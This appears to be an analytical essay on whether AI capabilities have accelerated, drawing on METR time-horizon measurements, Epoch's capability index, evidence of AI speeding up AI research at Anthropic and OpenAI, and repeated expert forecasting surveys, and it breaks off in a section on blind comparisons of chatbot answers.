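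The best horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. At the old pace it would have reached about seven hours, so growth has clearly been faster. The rise works out to a doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than METR's fitted trend, but the two figures come from different task sets.

The longest horizons are also the least certain. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (April 2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee noted that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66, and warned that the apparent acceleration might be an artefact. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier, that interval is consistent with doubling times from about two to four and a half months. Even the longest of these is well under seven months, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish a steady fast trend from one that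 was still speeding up.

### Is every doubling worth the same?

METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by estimating the shape of the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, and that outside that range it rises roughly as METR assumed. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted results left out of the fitting better than METR's did.

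GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes two years later. Between those lengths is a stretch where longer tasks are barely harder, so modest gains in ability could have produced much of the growth in the horizon over those years. This affects when progress seems to have sped up.

The flat stretch can't explain the growth since then, from about one hour to 27 hours, unless there is another flat stretch at longer task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian's data ended with the second task set, so they could not check the newest and longest tasks. They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

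### Why the horizon must accelerate near the end

Suppose AI eventually matches people at tasks of every length. Its success rate then stays above 50% however long the task is, so it has no finite time horizon. (This assumes tasks that people usually complete. A system that only matched people on projects where most of them fail would still have a finite horizon.)

If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it will pass a working year of 2,000 hours in under two years and a forty-year career in about three and a half, but it will always be finite. Anyone who expects AI to match people on tasks of every length by a particular date must therefore expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially before then.

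For example, suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. The doubling times then add up to 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after three years. After 18 months it is about 2,600 hours, or a little over a working year, and the rest of the growth happens in the remaining 18 months.

This need not mean an explosion in ability. Take a system with an α of 7, which completes 99.9% of one-minute tasks. If its β is 0.7, its horizon is 2^10 minutes, or about 17 hours. If developers halve β, so that the system's odds of success fall half as fast as tasks get longer, its horizon becomes 2^20 minutes, almost nine working years, though it is no better at one-minute tasks. If they bring β steadily down to zero, the horizon goes to infinity.

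The same thing happens if long tasks stop getting harder. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, but a year-long project may still require few skills that a month-long one doesn't. If difficulty levels off after a month, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a system that improves at a constant pace will quickly go from a time horizon of weeks to an unlimited one. A sharp upward bend in METR's chart would therefore be weak evidence that AI had begun to improve faster, because the bend could just mean that task length had become a poor measure of difficulty.

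As of 2025, METR had found no such bend. An exponential curve fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 could be the beginning of a bend, or a switch from one exponential trend to a steeper one.

### Epoch's capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on benchmark scores rather than human working time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes how it compares models that never took the same test. If models A and B both took an easy benchmark, and B and C both took a hard one, A and C can be compared through B. The method fits the logistic model to all the scores together, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

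The calculation ignores release dates, so it doesn't build in steady progress. The ability of the best models still rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also found that the time horizon grows by the same factor with each extra unit of ability. A gain of 0.55 units corresponds to a horizon about 7.6 times as long, so steady progress on the index means the horizon grows exponentially, doubling about every four months.

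Whether AI is "accelerating" thus depends partly on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals in the way that degrees Celsius do, so nobody can say whether a model was a big leap or a small step. This is a strong objection to reading much into the shape of a smooth curve, since a suitable change of scale can straighten any curve that keeps rising. It is a weaker objection to a sudden change of pace, because the scale would have to bend at exactly the level the best models had reached at the time. METR's scale may bend there because of its flat stretch, but it would be a coincidence if unrelated scales did too.

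Ho and colleagues also simulated a doubling in the pace of progress, and their method detected the change about three months later. If the pace doubled in the autumn of 2026, the index might not show it until early 2027.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found clear acceleration in three of the four measures it examined: the capability index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The study fitted eight kinds of curve to the measures and compared how well each predicted later results from earlier ones. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, however, so Epoch couldn't tell whether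 the pace had changed once or was still rising.

A single straight line best fit the results on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained them for this format. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

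The newest scores are higher still. Jaeho Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra took the lead with 166 points on the index's current scale. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, more than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. Epoch estimates that trend at 14 points a year since late 2024, so the eight-point gap between the two models equals about seven months of progress.

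A single high score does not establish a new trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (Forecasting AI Futures) reports that when Claude Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times. Older and newer scores also may not be strictly comparable, because Epoch has moved the index to a new statistical method, described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026).

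### Could growth be about to level off?

The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so the same data can also support a forecast that progress will slow. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025 and flattened after that. It fitted much more closely than METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues measured errors in units of time rather than on a logarithmic scale, which gives the latest models most of the weight.

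Later models soon exceeded the limit this curve predicted. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the limit should have been under five hours. Even the lower end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was five hours.

Ge and colleagues' main proposal has held up better. They treat a model's horizon as the product of its basic ability and the boost it gets from reasoning, each following an S-curve. They estimate that basic ability passed its steepest point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning model appeared, and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. They also proved that when several technologies with S-curves arrive one after another, their product grows roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. On this account, progress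 was never a single smooth exponential, and it will stall unless someone finds the next technology.

In METR's November report, the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months, but the report came only five months after the supposed turning point. Ge and colleagues don't claim to have a reliable forecast and consider continued exponential growth plausible. Like Epoch, they attribute the recent speed-up to reasoning, but the two groups differ over whether anything will replace reasoning once its gains run out.

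### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more, progress could keep accelerating without any single new technology driving it.

This can't explain the first speed-up. Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that Epoch's index accelerated at least 18 months before AI helped researchers much with coding. Popst suspects that companies were rapidly scaling up new training methods from a very low base, which can't last. *METR Time Horizons* likewise predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of what companies spend on compute.

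There is better evidence for a second speed-up at one company, Anthropic. METR worked inside the company from August to October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the capability index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other sources of uncertainty, METR put the true figure at around two but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

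METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very uncertain about that figure, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled and the causes add up, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the previous pace. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't judge most of this independently.

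In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. They also conflict less with a doubling than they seem to. If AI does half of a project 12 times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

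OpenAI's figures are more modest. Its internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than Epoch's trend, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team to keep their coding agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, people who would make that trade must think the agents multiply the remaining team's output by at least 1.7.

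OpenAI also estimated how often agents finish real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only two points for each month, and researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over as the agents improved.

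Even so, two hours is far less than 27. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time has grown much more slowly than in the forecasts. The rough curves also show slow growth, with the 80% horizon rising from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, although both figures lie far outside the range of the data.

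AI also lacks some of the abilities that research needs. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Researchers at OpenAI said that the main ideas behind its latest models had come mostly from people. In an earlier METR test, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, on a budget of up to $10,000 per run. People get a 1% gain for roughly $2,500. Stronger models have come out since that test.

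Opinion on the size of the effect changed quickly in 2026. Earlier in the year, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. This is direct evidence about the key mechanism, but one lab is a narrow basis for forecasting the whole field, particularly when OpenAI's index has sped up much less than Anthropic's.

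People outside the companies may not have noticed this second speed-up. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models can argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. That argument fails only when the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

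## Have experts' assessments sped up since 2022, and do they keep pace with measurements?

If AI has been improving faster, people who rate the field regularly should have noticed. Checking this requires asking similar people the same question more than once. Several groups now do that, but they mostly ask for forecasts, which should change differently over time than ratings of progress.

Suppose a researcher says in 2022 that her field is 20% of the way to human level and will get there in 2050. If the next few years go as she expected, her rating should rise but her date should stay at 2050. The date should move only if something surprises her, such as faster progress than she had assumed or a sign that less work remains. Her forecast can therefore stay the same during very fast progress if she expected that pace. If she keeps moving the date earlier, she keeps being surprised in the same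 direction.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey with 738 researchers in the summer of 2022 and with 2,778 in October 2023. The table shows Grace and colleagues' results for all three rounds. The dates come from averaging the respondents' probabilities, which gives a 2016 forecast of 45 years, a little longer than the median respondent's 40.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
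| 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of the same | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every job | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Progress faster in the second half of my time in the area | 67% | 56% | 60% |
| Progress faster in the first half | 10% | 18% | 17% |

Surveyed researchers' estimate of when AI will have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in about fifteen months, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but that doesn't explain the jump, because researchers from the new venues gave almost the same date as the others.

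The wording of the question makes a large difference. In 2023, people who named the year when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while people who estimated the chance within a fixed number of years put it 34 years away. That gap is wider than the 13-year shift between surveys, so neither date is very reliable on its own. But the shift itself looks real, because both surveys used both wordings and even 34 years is less than the combined 2022 answer of about 37.

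Forecasts for single tasks moved much less. Across 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry and writing a good history essay, the 50% date came forward by an average of one year, and for 11 of them it moved later. Part of the difference is that the tasks were expected sooner to begin with. If a task seemed ten years off in summer 2022 and its date moved a year earlier, it was under eight years off by October 2023, so the wait had shrunk by about a fifth. For outperforming people at everything, the wait shrank by about a third. Researchers still seem to have changed their minds more about AI's overall progress than about the individual tasks they were asked to consider. More oddly, 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey had later dates in the newer surveys, even though the date for outperforming people at everything had come forward.

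Answers to the question about pace don't show a growing sense of acceleration. Fewer people reported faster recent progress in 2023 than in 2016, even though the 2023 survey followed a year of major advances. However, respondents only compared the pace of progress in the second half of their time in the field with the first. If progress kept accelerating, a similar majority would report faster progress in every survey, and their answers wouldn't show how much faster it had become.

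The shares of progress covered are closer to what the 2021 prediction is about. Linear extrapolation from the 2023 answers gives 19 years to human level in the typical area, or 2042. The 2016 answers gave about 40 years, or 2056. For someone with six years in an area, an answer of 13% implies 40 more years and an answer of 24% implies 19, so ratings may have risen considerably. But the field also grew quickly, and in 2016 newcomers' answers implied much earlier dates than veterans' did, so a larger share of newcomers could lower the estimate even if nobody's rating changed.

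### A panel whose average barely moved

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked panellists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

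The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in those nine months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's hardly changed. Some individual answers changed much more than these averages, in both directions. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% went up by more than a point, 11% went down by more than a point, and 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

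A fifth of the step from credit cards to electricity is still some change, and the share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. The forecast is also for a fixed year, so it should hold steady if the nine months went roughly as the experts expected, however much AI improved. Or experts may not connect this year's results with AI's place in society in 2040, perhaps because they expect adoption to be slow.

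In the same round, LEAP asked experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms a strong professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it happens in 2039 or earlier. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median date gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

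The 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task, including physical ones, by 2047. The LEAP experts surveyed in spring 2026 thus seem somewhat more cautious, even though their milestone is easier. The comparison is loose because the two surveys asked different people and the LEAP question also required the panel to agree. Still, it gives no sign that experts' predicted dates kept moving rapidly earlier after the 2023 jump.

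### Forecasts and results

Experts whose forecasts held steady might simply have been right about the pace. LEAP's short-range questions suggest otherwise.

In the spring 2026 round, panellists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

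A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours over those roughly eight months means doubling about every seven months. That was METR's original trend for the 50% horizon, but horizons had been doubling about twice as fast since 2024. If the 80% horizon followed the faster trend, it would reach nearly eight hours by the end of the year, whereas the median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030. Together, the two expert forecasts imply that the doubling time would soon lengthen to two and a half years or more. Medians for separate questions needn't be consistent with each other, and a slowdown that severe could still happen, but METR's data showed no sign of one.

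In an earlier LEAP round, in November and December 2025, experts forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

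However, a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% means it solved five. The four best models before it had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. With so few problems, the margin of error on GPT-5.2's score runs from about 15% to 58%, so it had probably passed the experts' figure for 2026, but perhaps not by much. The experts' forecasts were also less far off than the median suggests, since LEAP panellists differed widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

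Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025, collected in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
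| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. They had some help, because about two thirds of the forecasts came in after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score to 71.7%.

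Some people who overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified had reasoned that scores climb fast on the steep part of an S-curve and so would soon approach the test's practical ceiling of about 90%. The reasoning was sound, but scores levelled off early. Members of the AI Futures Project, who mostly expect rapid progress, made similar errors. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer's worst result came from overestimating progress on SWE-bench Verified, and that Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen did the same on RE-Bench. All three still ranked high overall.

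Forecasters were furthest off on revenue. Many expected it to double or triple, and they started from a figure that was several months old. Epoch AI calculated that even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only about $19 billion. Actual revenue grew almost fivefold. Unlike a benchmark score, revenue has no maximum, so it's the sort of quantity for which exponential growth bias would cause the largest errors, although companies' sales may also just be hard to predict.

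These forecasters were not typical experts. They came largely from the AI Digest's own readership, most of those with experience in AI had five years or less of it, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their benchmark forecasts were close, while those of LEAP's more sceptical experts were too low. This does not show that early dates are right, because within the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as people who expected them sooner. Someone can predict this year's scores accurately and still be wrong about how much work will remain once AI systems reach the top of the tests' scales.

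### The revisions of late 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes revisions to its forecasts. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI automating its own development in 2027. In December 2025 the group moved its dates later. Its leader, Kokotajlo, wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave a new estimate of "around 2030", as reported in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

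The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, the group's forecasts got only slightly shorter (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

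Forecasts shortened sharply on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. With such AI, a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of reaching this milestone before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance of across-the-board superhuman performance before 2028.

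METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single reason. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In the summer of 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute had also asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was, in which two years before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. A doubling at one company is less than they were asked about, but it came with more than two years left before 2029.

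The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind three days later. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites METR's report, AI's successes in mathematics, and figures from the AI companies. Anthropic said that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most were spending over $7,000 a day on coding agents by the end of August, up from about $1,000 at the start of the summer.

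Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In a discussion with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

They disagree mostly about whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research when the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Kokotajlo thinks this loop will probably run a long way before it fizzles out, while Erdil doesn't think the evidence supports high confidence in that. Even so, Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 there will be AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

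### Faster progress, or less of it left?

A forecast arrival date depends on how much work the forecaster thinks remains and how quickly they expect the field to do it. Forecasters who revise only their estimate of the remaining work will change the date without changing their view of how fast the field is moving.

In its April revision, the AI Futures Project estimated a shorter doubling time for METR's horizon and lowered the horizon it thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. The lower requirement takes about 1.6 fewer doublings to reach. At four months each, those doublings explain roughly six months of the year and a half by which Kokotajlo's date moved. The faster trend and any other changes to the model would have to explain the rest.

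The November revision started from a faster pace of progress. If two years of work remain at the old pace, doubling the pace moves the expected date from the end of 2028 to the end of 2027. This example is cruder than the group's model, which already assumed that AI would speed up research to some extent. But one of the group's simpler calculations was similar. It assumed that AI's "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments are worth running) would keep improving at its recent rate, and it predicted a superhuman AI researcher between July and September 2027.

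The group also ran its full model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median arrival date in those histories was February 2027, earlier than the straight line gave. AI that speeds up research this much usually has better research taste already, typically about equal to that of a median human researcher, so evidence about the pace changed the model's estimate of how far AI had already come. When the group also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later again, because acceleration grew more slowly in the histories that met both conditions.

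Patel revised his view more because he changed his mind about what AI still needs to be able to do. He accepts that AI has shown little ability to ask profound new questions, but argues that AI research needs this less than mathematics does, since a company mainly cares whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter. If so, lacking this ability is a smaller obstacle to automating AI research than it once seemed, and automation can look closer without any new evidence about the speed of progress.

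An expert can also see rapid acceleration and conclude that the goal is no nearer. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to be superhuman within a few years at engineering systems of many linked chips. Lambert thinks this explains why researchers at leading companies feel that AI will soon outdo them, but doubts that easier experiments will make the models dramatically different in nature. If surveyed, Lambert might report very fast progress and a distant date for the goal.

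METR dated the acceleration at Anthropic to October 2025, a year before most people revised their forecasts, so the revisions in November 2026 don't mean that AI sped up that month. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi complains that many of the updates corrected earlier failures to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. Waiting for an outside evaluator was reasonable, because the companies also had an interest in seeming fast, but it means that judgements can jump when a trusted report comes out, long after the progress it describes. A plot of forecasts by date would show a leap in November 2026 that doesn't appear in the capability index.

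### When work feels faster than it is

People can also be wrong about speed in their own work, as METR found in a 2025 trial. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

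Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the study's summary of the results. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, when it had actually increased it by 19%. Their prediction was off by 43 percentage points, and doing the work corrected it by only 4. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

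METR assigned AI use at random, so developers saving AI for their hardest tasks can't explain the slowdown. The researchers checked twenty features of the setting that might explain it, and the slowdown held up across their analyses, although they couldn't entirely rule out an effect of the experiment itself. The study covered only sixteen people, all working on code they knew intimately, and tested AI tools from early 2025.

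METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers from the first study, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so both intervals include zero effect.

These figures are probably too low. Some developers kept work out of the experiment because they expected AI to speed it up and didn't want to risk doing it unaided. According to METR, many had also begun to run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measured how much they got done. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes the new data as an unreliable signal for such reasons. METR still thinks the AI of late 2025 likely made these developers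 faster. If so, the developers' impressions and the measurements now at least agree on the direction of the effect.

The developers had some idea of where AI helped, though in the first experiment they were wrong about whether it sped them up or slowed them down overall. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second experiment and found a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had said beforehand would go much faster with AI.

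The trial tested people's judgment of single, timed tasks that they had just finished. A researcher judging the pace of a whole field has no such timings and has to take in thousands of other people's work, so there is little reason to expect a more accurate answer. But the error could go either way, since developers overrated AI's effect on their own work at a time when LEAP's experts were underrating its test scores.

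At Anthropic, perceived speed has risen much faster than measured speed. In October 2026, staff reported a twelvefold gain in productivity, double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model, according to The Indian Express. The measured pace had only about doubled in a year. Infobae reports that METR gave the staff's answers little weight, partly because staff had put little effort into them, but such answers do feed into forecasts. One calculation by Lifland and colleagues extrapolates self-reported productivity gains and gives a date of mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. They warn that self-reports may be too optimistic, but this is the latest date that any of their simple methods produced.

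## Can people still perceive progress once AI matches or exceeds them?

Anthropic's staff may overrate how much AI helps them, but they can follow most of what it does. Once AI reaches the level of the people judging it, they could underrate its progress. They may keep raising their standard for what counts as human-level, or they may become unable to tell a good answer from a better one. Either could make progress seem to slow down just when, according to the 2021 prediction, it should seem to speed up.

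### The finish line moves

In Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023), the software engineer Steve Newman argued that with some problems, people can't see the whole task until they have solved parts of it, so each success makes the task look bigger. His main example is self-driving cars. A car has to stay in its lane before it can go out on the road and encounter windblown trash, and it has to handle trash before it can drive enough miles to encounter many fire crews. Sixteen years after a promising contest in 2007, driverless cars had covered millions of miles, and engineers were still finding new obstacles. People had started putting traffic cones on the cars' hoods to interfere with them, and one car had stopped in wet concrete.

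Newman gives the same explanation for the "AI effect", the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. People once assumed a computer would have to master thinking to play chess, because the only chess players they knew were human. Then programmers built decent chess programs that had very little to do with general intelligence. On this account, changing the standard is a fair correction, because nobody could have known how little general intelligence chess required until a machine played it.

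To see how this affects ratings, suppose human-level ability in some field takes 150 skills, and AI masters five more each year. Researchers know of only 50 at the start and discover the other 100 over ten years.

| Year | Skills mastered | Skills known to be needed | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 75 | 150 | 50% |
| 15 | 100 | 150 | 67% |
| 20 | 125 | 150 | 83% |
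| 25 | 150 | 150 | 100% |

The rating stays at 50% for ten years while AI's skills triple, and it starts to rise only when researchers stop finding new requirements. Discovering new requirements therefore holds ratings down at first and shifts more of their rise toward the end of the period. It would slow the rise near the end only if researchers kept discovering large new requirements until then.

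The effect also depends on when someone asks. A researcher looking back from year 10 using the full list will say the field went from 17% to 50%, but two surveys taken ten years apart would both have found 50%. Hanson's rule of judging a field as people conceived it twenty years earlier would keep the list at its original 50 skills. If AI mastered those skills first, the rating would reach 100% by year 5.

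In the extreme form of the AI effect, people remove every task from the list once AI solves it, so the rating stays at zero until AI solves the last one. Researchers don't seem to go that far. The shares they gave in 2023 implied a much shorter wait than those from 2016, and some people have since taken requirements off the list. Patel, for example, removed the ability to ask profound new questions.

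Critics also seem to be running out of requirements to add. In 2023 Newman thought that language models were missing, among other things, the ability to do extended work with revision and backtracking. Since then, time horizons have gone from a few minutes to 27 hours. In Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from August 2025, he was sure that AI still lacked something but couldn't say what, and he found the gaps harder and harder to describe.

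He doesn't take this to mean that few gaps remain. At the computer graphics conferences he used to attend, each year's films looked real until the next year's showed what had been missing, such as the way hair moves. Better AI may expose missing abilities in the same way. But these would be harder to notice, because everyone at those conferences knew what real hair looked like, while few people know what a better answer to a hard physics problem would look like.

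### Telling strong models from stronger ones

The largest source of blind comparisons is Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a question and choose between answers from two unnamed models. With enough votes, it can detect differences too small for an individual to notice. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a preference takes about 200 votes if people prefer the better model 60% of the time, and about 4,900 if they prefer it 52% of the time. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) treats such estimates as best cases because they assume that the votes are independent.

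One public test, described in VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o*, gave each visitor at most twenty pairs of answers. Even if visitors preferred one model's answers 60% of the time, about a quarter of them would finish with a tie or a majority for the other model. The site's creator also asked both models for short, unformatted answers and used a version of GPT-5 that didn't reason first. These choices made the models harder to identify, but they also excluded reasoning, which had driven much of the recent progress.

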